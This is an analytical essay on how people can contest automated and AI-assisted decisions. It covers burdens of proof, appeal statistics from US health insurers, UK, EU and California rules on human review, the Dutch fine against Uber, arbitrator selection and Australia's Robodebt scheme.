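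Making the company send every relevant counterfactual takes much more work as the number of forbidden features grows. Huang and Grote give an example in which an applicant would not have been helped by being white or by being a man, but would have been helped by being both. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of features. Three forbidden features give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

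Huang and Grote also distinguish between enough evidence to start a review and enough to overturn the decision, which makes the two papers easier to reconcile. A strange result for a record similar to the applicant's is a decent reason to review the decision but a poor reason to reverse it. An appeals form that requires proof before anyone opens the file will turn away many people who are right.

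Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is a mistake in the record whose correction would change the outcome. To find one, the applicant needs to see the data and rerun the model with the right values. Another is relevant information that the model never considered, such as the drafts and version history of a student flagged by cheating-detection software.

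The third kind is less familiar. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. With different choices, they would have got a model that was just as accurate overall but disagreed about some individuals. Imagine that a company trains 100 such models, of which 30 would accept the applicant and 70 would reject them. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the models have it wrong. In general,

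$$\Pr(\text{the model is wrong about this person}) \;\geq\; \min(\text{share accepting},\ \text{share rejecting})$$

provided the record is accurate and the company has no good reason to prefer the model it happened to use. A 30–70 split is still a thin basis for reversal, since most of the models favored rejection. It's a much better reason to have a person look again. Unanimity doesn't prove much either, because all 100 models learned from the same data and may share the same mistake.

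The applicant can't produce the third kind alone, because only the company or its supplier can train the other models or let someone rerun the existing one. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this may be costly and may expose business secrets, but argue that without it the right to contest could become meaningless.

### When the other side has the evidence

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with disabilities in Idaho challenged cuts to their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The state had used a formula to set the budgets and, according to Pi and colleagues, claimed that the formula was a trade secret.

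This made it impossible for the plaintiffs to show that the formula was wrong. They argued instead that Idaho had given them no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. The US Constitution requires a state to give people due process, which includes a fair chance to object, before it takes away a benefit like this one. Under this argument, the plaintiffs didn't have to prove a mathematical error in a formula they couldn't see, and the state's secrecy helped their case.

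It worked, with help from a coalition that kept up the pressure, and led to the 2017 settlement requiring Idaho to replace the formula. The state had still not fully carried out the settlement fourteen years after the dispute began.

Pi and colleagues recommend that other challengers also frame their cases around procedural rights instead of relying only on technical arguments. That seems like good advice, with two limits. Someone who wins on procedural grounds may still face the same cut, because the state may be able to explain its decision properly and then make it again. Constitutional due process also binds only governments, so the warehouse applicant in Denver can't use it against a private employer.

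Private companies have also fought over access. UnitedHealth, which faces a class action over an algorithm it used in coverage decisions, tried to limit what it had to hand over, arguing that broad access to the details was unnecessary. Companies have a real interest in keeping a valuable model from competitors, but that interest justifies only restricting who sees it. A judge, an appeals reviewer or an expert bound to confidentiality could examine the model without publishing it, and courts often handle commercial secrets this way. A law that simply lets the deployer withhold the information and send a notice about it leaves out this option.

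### Who is left by the deadline

Delay hurts the person appealing. Colorado's 30 days are short for a bureaucracy, but the warehouse has probably hired someone else by then. If the period for appealing starts on the day of the decision, much of it may also pass before the reasons arrive, so it would be fairer to start it when the person has both the reasons and the data. Where a decision cuts an existing benefit, the institution can keep paying until the appeal ends, which also removes its incentive to be slow. The Arkansas agency that cut people's home care instead argued that they had to finish its own appeals process before going to court, until the state's supreme court rejected the argument.

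The best figures on how many people get their case heard come from US health insurance, in two reports by KFF, a health policy research organization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers prior authorization, where the insurer has to approve care in advance, in private plans for people on Medicare, who are mostly over 65. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care people have already had, in plans they buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov.

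| 2024 | Medicare Advantage | HealthCare.gov plans |
|---|---|---|
| What insurers denied | Requests for care | Bills after care, from providers in the plan's network |
| Denials | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) | About 85 million (19% of claims) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | Under 1% |
| Share of appeals that changed the result | 80.7%, in full or in part | About a third |

The figures include all denials, whether or not AI was involved. The two columns also measure different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which insurers are fairer. Patients waiting for an operation have more reason to appeal than patients disputing a bill, and they probably get more help from their doctors.

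Even so, most denials in both columns go unchallenged, partly because people don't know they can challenge them. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of insured adults, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Members of marketplace plans filed at least 5,881 appeals to outside reviewers in 2024, about seven for every 100,000 in-network denials. Reasons are also scarce. When marketplace insurers reported to the government why they had denied in-network claims, the most common answer, at 36%, was "other."

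Some of the missing appeals don't matter. A clinic that misspelled a patient's name may just send in a new claim, which the insurer then pays, though the original still counts as denied. Some patients accept that the insurer was right. But nobody can tell from these figures how many people are in each group.

### What an overturn rate leaves out

If four in five appeals succeed, it doesn't follow that four in five denials were wrong. Nor does it follow that the appeals process works, though the insurer might cite the same figure as evidence that it does. A made-up example shows why.

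Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 requests, and 12,000 of the denials are wrong. If 1,000 people appeal and 800 win, the overturn rate is 80%. But the appeals have corrected under 7% of the wrong denials, and the other 11,200 people still don't have the care they should have had.

Now suppose we don't know about the 12,000 and have only the appeals to go on. Assume that the reviewers decided every appeal correctly. At one extreme, everyone who didn't appeal had a correct denial, and the 800 are the only errors, so the error rate is 0.8%. At the other extreme, all 99,000 unappealed denials were wrong as well, and the error rate is 99.8%. With $N$ denials, $A$ appeals and $W$ wins, the true error rate $e$ can be anywhere in the range

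$$\frac{W}{N} \;\leq\; e \;\leq\; \frac{W+(N-A)}{N}$$

Nobody believes the upper figure, but the appeals data don't rule it out or help us choose between, say, 5% and 40%. The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 gives a range of about 9% to 98%, and even the 9% is uncertain. KFF cautions that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked a document, in which case the denial may have been reasonable at the time.

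The overturn rates of individual insurers are just as hard to interpret. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene's higher rate could mean that it denies carelessly, that it is generous on appeal, or that its doctors often forget the paperwork. Since the start of 2026, insurers have had to publish the share of requests they approve after an appeal, and KFF mentions a bill in Congress that would penalize them for having too many denials overturned. That could backfire badly, because the easiest way for an insurer to lower its overturn rate is to reject more appeals.

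Looking at some of the cases that nobody appealed gives a much better answer. In the example, the insurer's regulator picks 400 of the 99,000 unappealed denials at random and has independent reviewers decide them again. They find 45 errors, or 11.25%. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.1125 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1125 \times 0.8875}{400}} \;\approx\; 0.1125 \pm 0.031$$

or roughly 8% to 14%. Adding the 800 successful appeals, the insurer made somewhere between 8,900 and 15,000 wrong denials, and its appeals process corrected between 5% and 9% of them. The range of possible error rates was 99 percentage points wide, and 400 files have cut it to about six. The number of files hardly depends on the size of the insurer, either. The same 400 would do for a million denials.

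The result depends on the quality of the second review. Reviewers who know that every file is a denial may assume that denial is normal, so it helps to mix in some approvals. They also need more than the original file. If the record wrongly states that a patient never tried a cheaper drug, a second reviewer reading the same record will make the same mistake. Somebody has to contact the 400 patients and their doctors and ask what is missing. This takes some work, but not much for an organization that makes 100,000 denials.

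### Moving the work to the institution

Random re-review measures the problem, but it helps only the 45 people whose errors it finds. Three other changes could get more cases heard.

One option is to shift the burden of proof. Huang and Grote observe that developers and decision makers have to show that a model is reliable in general, while the affected person has to find the error in their own case. This puts the burden in an individual case on the side with less evidence. Under a fairer rule, the person would only have to show a serious possibility of error, and the institution would then have to defend the decision. The Denver employer can't prove that the applicant would have been a bad worker, but it can show that the record was accurate, that somebody had tested the software on similar applicants, and that a person considered any new evidence the applicant sent. If it kept this secret,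 it would lose the appeal. Idaho would likewise have had to disclose its formula or give up the cuts.

Shifting the burden of proof to the decision-maker means that some correct decisions will be overturned. A lender that can't defend a refusal may have to lend to someone who then defaults, which is bad for both of them. So the case for shifting the burden is strongest where a wrongful denial does far more damage than a wrongful approval, as with home care for disabled people. Shifting the burden also doesn't help people who never file a challenge.

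Collective filing would reach a few more of them. It lets a union, a patients' group or a charity bring one complaint for many people, which saves effort and can reveal patterns that no single file contains. Five hundred rejected applicants who compare their ages and work histories may be able to tell whether age affected the decisions, which a 58-year-old applicant can't tell from one rejection. They have to find each other first, and the details in a notice can help with that. If every rejection letter carried the system's name and version number, a charity that collected the letters could see which came from the same model.

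But collective cases can be slow. Pi and colleagues think the Workday case has taken so long partly because it involves thousands of applicants and many different employers. A company can also weaken a group by settling generously with its most determined members. Even if the group wins, the result may not be a system-level remedy, meaning a change that covers everyone the system affects.

The most thorough change is automatic review, in which a second person checks a denial without anyone having to ask. Nobody drops out, because there's nothing to file. It may also be less expensive than it sounds. In the example, if each file took half an hour, checking all 99,000 unappealed denials would take 49,500 hours, or about 28 people working for a year. If the reviewers caught every error, they would spend between four and five hours for each person helped. That is obviously worth it for a denied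 cancer treatment, but not for a denied $30 refund.

Between these extremes, an institution could automatically review the decisions that are most likely to be wrong, such as those close to the threshold or those on which equally good models disagree. It would still need to check some of the others at random, in case the model is confidently wrong about a whole group of people. Automatic review should supplement the right to appeal, because the person affected often knows something that a reviewer won't find in the file.

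### If AI writes the appeals

Some institutions will object that appeals are about to become too easy. An AI model can read a denial letter and draft a decent reply in a minute, and KFF expects such tools may help patients and their doctors appeal. If everyone uses one, reviewers could receive more long, confident letters than they can handle, some with invented facts. People with urgent and well-founded cases would then wait behind everyone else.

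The worry is reasonable, but few denials are appealed now. If everyone denied by a Medicare Advantage plan in 2024 had appealed, there would have been about nine times as many appeals. That is a lot of work, but a process can cap it by allowing only one appeal per denial. Many of the extra appeals would also have merit. Suppose that in the earlier example AI tools raise the number of appeals from 1,000 to 50,000, and 9,000 of them succeed. The overturn rate falls from 80% to 18%, so the insurer can accurately complain that most appeals now fail, but the process corrects 9,000 errors instead of 800. We would also know more about the insurer's error rate, which would now be somewhere between 9% and 59%.

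Some simple choices would keep the volume of appeals manageable. The appeal form can ask for specific facts and documents instead of a letter, because AI has made persuasive prose easy to produce but has not made it easier to get a genuine test result from a clinic. Reviewers can take urgent cases first and group appeals that make the same point. If 3,000 people object to the same rule, someone should probably review that rule. Charging a fee would also reduce the number of appeals, but mostly by deterring poor people. Refusing letters that appear to come from an AI would be worse, because it would hurt people who have no lawyer or write poor English, and they gain the most from AI's help.

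Institutions are also using this technology. Since January 2026, the US government has been testing AI and similar tools for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states. An insurer or agency that uses AI to process more requests at lower cost can spend part of the savings on reviewers, and will have to if the rules tie the number of reviewers to the number of denials.

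## Who decides the appeal, and who pays them

The person who reviews an appeal usually works for the organization that made the decision. Even a conscientious reviewer may have only two minutes for each case, no information beyond what the system used, and a manager who questions every reversal. Laws on automated decisions often require a human reviewer, but they differ in how much the reviewer must do.

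### What the laws require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

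The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because an employee can simply approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a credit score, if the lender then draws strongly on it.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, the organization must tell the person about the decision and let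 them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The organization itself provides the human intervention, so nobody outside it has to look at the case.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement," so having someone sign it without reviewing it doesn't take it outside the rules. But an organization that meaningfully involves a person before the decision doesn't have to provide a review under Article 22C afterward. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an HR manager who looks at clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. This counts as meaningful involvement, so the employee can't use Article 22C to get a second opinion, even if the manager misjudged the case.

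Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. A government could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping or to permit it.

California's new law, SB 947, covers decisions to discipline or fire employees and takes effect on July 1, 2027. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the output, and can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice, a person's contact details and, on request, a description of their own data, but no right to appeal.

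The June version of the bill, analyzed in *SB 947* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), was stronger. It required the reviewer to investigate independently, and it also protected contractors. In the final law, the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty badge reader records a warehouse worker as late ten times, the reviewer can open the badge records, count ten late arrivals and confirm the system's recommendation to fire the worker.

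Uber, Lyft and dozens of business groups opposed the bill. The final version covers only employees, which probably leaves out most ride-hailing drivers, because California generally treats them as independent contractors. Lawmakers also removed workers' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. They had some reason to compromise, since the governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before. They also added a useful provision that once an enforcement case shows the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system.

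### Uber's automated suspensions

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for leaving humans out of decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated the drivers too low. Drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

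The complaints came from 171 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) records that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, submitted them to the French regulator in 2020. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

Uber disputes both the factual and the legal findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reports Uber's reply that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. By October, Uber had appealed, and no court had given a final ruling. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, Uber has stopped the violations.

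Uber's €825 million fine came six years after the complaint and doesn't repay a driver who lost income in 2018, though it is the second-largest under the GDPR and other companies will have noticed it. The data protection authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Review might have helped many drivers, depending on what the reviewer did. Uber's software flagged some drivers for detours that seemed intended to raise the fare, and a reviewer who looked only at the route would have seen the same detours without learning the reason for them.

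### How often people defer to the machine

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students missed it about four times in ten, while students without an aid missed almost none. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they took it about two-thirds of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

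These were students in a laboratory, but officials also seldom overrule the systems they use at work. Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise the risk level, but a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. The score may usually have been reasonable, so this doesn't prove that officers were deferring to it. To find out, we would need to know what they did when the score was wrong.

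*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines this among call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families without the workers' knowledge. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, unlike a reviewer who sees only the score.

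So people don't always defer, and how the job is set up seems to make a large difference. But in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green thinks an agency should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. That seems right, and it is a much stricter test than those in the three laws above.

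### What a real review needs

Reviewers need enough time to read each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had picked out claims in which the test didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that it used simple sorting technology and reviewed these claims after patients had received care. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A deployer's budget for reviewers therefore often shows whether it expects them to read the cases.

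Reviewers also need evidence that the system didn't supply. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also in draft, would have the reviewer consider the data the system used and anything new from the person affected. SB 947's "independent investigation" would have gone further by making the reviewer look for evidence. At Uber, for example, a reviewer can look up the passenger's complaint, but the driver can't.

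A reviewer has to be able to reverse the decision without asking the team that built the system. The ICO's drafts include this, along with training in how the system can fail. They also rule out occasional spot checks as a substitute for human involvement, because most decisions would go unchecked. The final guidance on automated decisions may differ, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

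Reviewers can formally have this authority and still be afraid to use it if they could be punished for missing a target. naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need in a nursing home. UnitedHealth has said that the tool only guides care and doesn't decide coverage, but the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. Former employees said that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed that target.

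A deployer can protect reviewers by judging them on whether later evidence supports their decisions, and by withholding their individual reversal rates from the managers who pay for the reversals. The deployer still needs the overall rate. The ICO advises organizations to track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

### Two ways to judge a defective car

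Reviewers can also work outside the company, but then someone has to choose and pay them. All fifty US states have "lemon laws," which entitle the buyer of a persistently defective car to a refund or a replacement. Buyers often have to go through car makers' own arbitration programs first, an example of legal endogeneity. Shauhin Talesh's *How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters* (2012) compares California, where manufacturers pay for the arbitration, with Vermont, where the state does. Talesh attended four training sessions for California arbitrators over 18 months and did 59 interviews across the two systems.

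California's car manufacturers hire outside organizations to run the hearings. These organizations recruit and train the arbitrators, and one arbitrator hears each case. Over two or three days, trainers taught arbitrators to put aside what they knew about legal procedure and follow the program. Arbitrators got a manual with selected parts of the law and the organization's interpretation of them, and trainers forbade any further legal research. Trainers also told them not to investigate, because even asking a buyer how the defect affected their use of the car might amount to helping one side. They discouraged arbitrators from appointing an independent mechanic, which takes time and money.

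These rules apply equally to both sides, but they suit the manufacturer because it has the repair records and often brings its own expert, which buyers rarely do. Manufacturers are also repeat players, parties that appear in many similar disputes and can plan across them, and this gave them influence over the procedure. After a few manufacturers complained that buyers took too long, one of the organizations advised arbitrators to give each side 20 minutes for its main case. A trainer admitted to Talesh that the manufacturers' involvement was hard to defend.

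In Vermont, the governor appoints a board of three citizens, a car dealer and a technical expert. New members got the whole statute and very little training. They saw it as their job to ask questions, especially when a buyer didn't know what to say, and the technical expert could tell the others when a manufacturer's account of a fault was doubtful. Some of the rules were stricter than California's. For example, the board didn't accept hearsay, and both sides had to file documents at least five days before the hearing. These rules might have hurt buyers without lawyers if the board had left them to make their case without help.

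Between 1996 and 2007, buyers got a refund or replacement far more often in Vermont than in California. About half of the buyers who won in California instead received something the state's lemon law doesn't provide for, such as another repair attempt or repayment of an expense. Consumers, manufacturers and state regulators all agreed that these were not real wins, although the arbitrator had formally ruled for the buyer. An AI appeal could easily produce the same kind of win. A rejected job applicant might win a second run through the software that rejected them, and the employer could count this toward its overturn rate.

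Talesh doesn't claim that the design of the two systems caused the different results. Two states are too few, and the cases may have differed. Talesh asked both programs for their complaint files to check, but both refused. Parties settled before the hearing in 28% of cases in Vermont and 30% in California, so California's manufacturers probably weren't just settling more of the strong claims. But Vermont buyers could choose between the state board and a manufacturer's program, and those with the best cases may have chosen the board. The study is most convincing about how an outside arbitrator can absorb a company's view of the law without taking a bribe or even meeting anyone from the company.

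### Choosing the arbitrator

Letting both sides help choose the arbitrator may be a good safeguard. US brokers and their customers do this when a customer accuses a broker of mistreatment. A computer generates a random list of arbitrators, each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the rankings determine who hears the case.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 9,000 of these cases in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018). They found that some arbitrators consistently favored the industry and others favored consumers, and that the industry-friendly ones were 40% more likely to be selected. The candidates came from random lists and both sides had a say in the selection, but the firms knew more about the candidates.

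A made-up example shows how this works. A list has six names, three who lean toward firms and three who lean toward consumers. The firm has met all of them before, and strikes two who lean toward consumers. The customer has never heard of any of them and strikes two of the remaining four at random. A computer then picks one of the last two. The chance of getting someone who leans toward consumers is now

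$$\frac{1}{4} = 25\%$$

compared with 50% if nobody had struck anyone, or if the customer had known whom to strike. The customer has used exactly the same rights as the firm and is worse off than if neither side had any.

The bias toward firms gets worse if arbitrators want more work. Firms keep striking arbitrators known for generous awards from the list of candidates, while customers, who don't know about these reputations, do nothing to offset this. In Egan and colleagues' economic model, competition for cases therefore pushes all arbitrators to favor the industry. They concluded that limiting both sides' influence over the choice of arbitrator could significantly improve results for consumers.

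An AI appeals panel would have the same problem if the deployer had any say in who sat on it, because an insurer might see the same adjudicator hundreds of times and a patient only once. Assigning cases by lot, with exceptions only for real conflicts of interest, avoids this, as does paying adjudicators a salary for a fixed term instead of a fee for each case. Somebody still has to appoint them, and a governor can be friendly to the car industry too. But an appointment is public and covers many cases, so opponents have a specific decision to contest.

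### Europe's dispute bodies for online platforms

The EU has tried another arrangement for people whose posts or accounts a platform has removed or restricted, often with the help of AI. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets them take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user, not the platform, chooses the body. Users pay little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The body can't link its members' pay to who wins.

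Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, charged platforms a flat €95 a case when it opened in 2024. It had started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, the panel that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. A flat fee is the same whichever side wins, but a body earns more when it gets more cases, and users are unlikely to bring cases to a body that always rules against them. These bodies might therefore lean slightly toward users, which is the reverse of the problem with arbitrators. The regulator can withdraw the certificate of a body that stops being impartial.

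The bigger weakness is that platforms can refuse to carry out the rulings, though they must engage with the process in good faith. According to the European Commission, the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Those disputes are very few compared with the tens of millions of internal appeals that platforms receive in a year. As with insurance, the 52% is weak evidence of how many moderation decisions are wrong.

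Appeals Centre Europe reported a higher rate for its first months, with users winning about three-quarters of roughly 1,500 decisions. Many of these were default rulings, made because the platform hadn't sent the disputed post. This policy is sensible but has limited force here, since a platform that ignored the request for the post can also ignore the ruling.

| | Who pays | Who picks the adjudicator | Do rulings bind the company? |
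|---|---|---|---|
| California lemon-law programs | Manufacturers | An organization the manufacturers hire | Yes, if the buyer accepts |
| Vermont's lemon-law board | The state | The governor | Yes |
| US securities arbitration | Both sides, through fees | Both sides, from a random list | Yes |
| EU platform dispute bodies | Mostly platforms | The user picks the body | No |

None of these is obviously the best. For AI decisions, a reasonable combination would be a levy on all deployers in an industry, paid whether or not they have cases, with adjudicators assigned by lot and rulings that bind the deployer. The levy would keep any single company from threatening to take its business elsewhere, though the industry as a whole could still lobby to cut the levy.

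### Satisfied users and working appeals

Companies often judge an appeals process by asking users what they thought of it. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested whether better appeals improve users' opinions. In a large online experiment, people faced an unfavorable automated moderation decision and got one of several kinds of appeal, or none. They then rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the system was and how much control they felt. None of the appeal designs raised these ratings above those of people who had no appeal.

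The experiment measured opinions, but an appeal that restores wrongly deleted posts is valuable even if people still dislike the platform. What people wrote in their appeals may help explain the result. Besides the decision itself, they contested the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the whole idea of moderating content, and changing the appeal form does little about those.

High ratings can also mislead, because an employee who listens politely and then changes nothing could still get a very good score. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterward, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late still thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did.

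Appellants' satisfaction matters because people who feel humiliated won't come back, but it can't show whether an appeal gives them any leverage. A regulator could test that better by mixing 50 invented files, each containing a serious error, into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they reverse. Reversing 40 would show that the review corrects errors, while reversing only five would show that it doesn't, even if appellants report being satisfied.

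### The case for internal review

An outside panel is slow, and it has to learn things that an employee already knows. An internal reviewer can see the full file, call the warehouse, recognize a fault that appeared last week and restore an account the same afternoon. A suspended driver with rent to pay may be better off with a decent answer within days than an excellent one in three months. The ICO's draft gives organizations up to one month to respond, and the EU's dispute bodies normally have 90 days.

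Internal reviewers can also be generous. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed most of the denials that people appealed in 2024. Nobody ordered each reversal, but the insurers knew that an outside reviewer came next. If an insurer upholds its own denial, it must forward the case to an independent reviewer that works for the government, even if the patient doesn't ask. This is a good design because the insurer can't rely on the patient giving up after the first refusal, and it has a reason to fix the easy cases itself.

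The same could work for most AI decisions. The deployer would get a short time to correct its own mistakes, perhaps a week when someone has lost their income. If it refused or missed the deadline, the case would go automatically to an outside adjudicator whose decision would be binding. The outside stage would be expensive for trivial disputes, so there would have to be a threshold, which the deletion of an account someone uses to run a business might meet but the deletion of a comment probably wouldn't.

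### AI reviewers

AI could do some of this reviewing. It can read the whole file every time, in any language and at very low cost. It would also largely remove two of the main problems with human reviewers, fatigue and concern about promotion. It's easy to test, because a regulator can give it 5,000 planted cases instead of 50.

The main technical worry is that it will repeat the original mistake. A wrong decision survives review only if the reviewer misses it as well:

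$$\Pr(\text{error survives}) = \Pr(\text{first decision wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{first decision wrong})$$

Suppose a system gets 10% of its decisions wrong. A reviewer who misses one in ten of those errors leaves 1% of all decisions wrong. An AI reviewer trained on the same past decisions might miss eight in ten, which leaves 8% wrong. It could still do very well on general tests, because it would agree with the first system on the 90% of cases that were right. Planted cases should therefore include mistakes the first system actually made.

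Control over the reviewer is a harder problem. A deployer that wants 200 human reviewers to be stricter has to tell them, and some may object or keep a copy of the instruction. It can make an AI reviewer stricter by changing a sentence in its instructions, and hardly anyone needs to know. The deployer should therefore not be able to adjust the system that judges its appeals. An outside body could avoid much of this problem by running its own AI reviewer and recording every change to its instructions.

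An AI reviewer can't replace the human under current European law, since both Article 22 and the UK's Article 22C give people a right to human intervention. But a deployer could let the AI reverse a denial on its own and require a person to confirm every rejected appeal. Some undeserving appeals would succeed, and people would learn which arguments work on the AI, so the deployer would have to check a sample of the reversals. The human reviewers would have fewer files to read, so they could spend more time on each.

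## From single rulings to changes in the system

Even a well-informed reviewer with a secure job normally decides one case at a time, so an institution can lose hundreds of appeals without changing how it treats anyone who didn't appeal.

### Settling the cases that might set a precedent

The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained part of this in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). A repeat player such as an insurer cares about the rule a court lays down as well as the money at issue. It can settle the cases it is likely to lose, before a judge writes an opinion that others could cite, and take those it is likely to win to trial. A claimant with a single case has little use for a precedent and will sensibly accept a good offer. Over the years, the published rulings come to favor the insurer, even if every judge is fair and every claimant who settled was satisfied.

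Companies can also move disputes out of court, as car makers did with California's lemon-law arbitration. An arbitrator's ruling there doesn't bind later cases, so the manufacturer has less need to settle.

Researchers often find that stronger parties have only a modest advantage in court. *How the "Haves" Come Out Ahead in the Twenty-First Century* (Talesh, 2013) cites a study of 5,904 cases in 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970, in which stronger parties did only slightly better. But that study counted only cases that judges decided, and repeat players get much of their advantage from cases that never reach a decision.

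### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a program the Australian government began in 2015 to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. It was simple automation without machine learning, and the calculation that caused the trouble was a division by 26.

People on benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed their pay for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread the year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported. Anyone who failed to do so got a bill.

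A hypothetical student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The average is A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight for six months. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an expert report for the later inquiry that its author described in Austaxpolicy.

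The government had warnings from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the social services department, which was responsible for the law, advised that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. The human services department, which ran the payments, found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. Much of this account comes from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the inquiry's findings.

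People who disputed a debt could eventually take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an outside body that could overturn the decision. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He directed the human services department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. One of the department's lawyers reviewed the ruling and found no grounds for appeal.

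The department kept averaging other people's income. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal, because of averaging, was not satisfied that a debt was accurate. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a minister giving the number as 424. In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging.

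Carney and many of the others sat in the tribunal's first tier, where hearings were private and decisions were not published. An appeal would have moved the case to the second tier and made it public, so the department kept the rulings quiet by not appealing. It also didn't mention them to other tribunal members, who went on deciding similar cases without knowing that the department had accepted defeat on the same point. Some accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions Carney had relied on. The department then used the disagreement among members as a reason to disregard the rulings against it.

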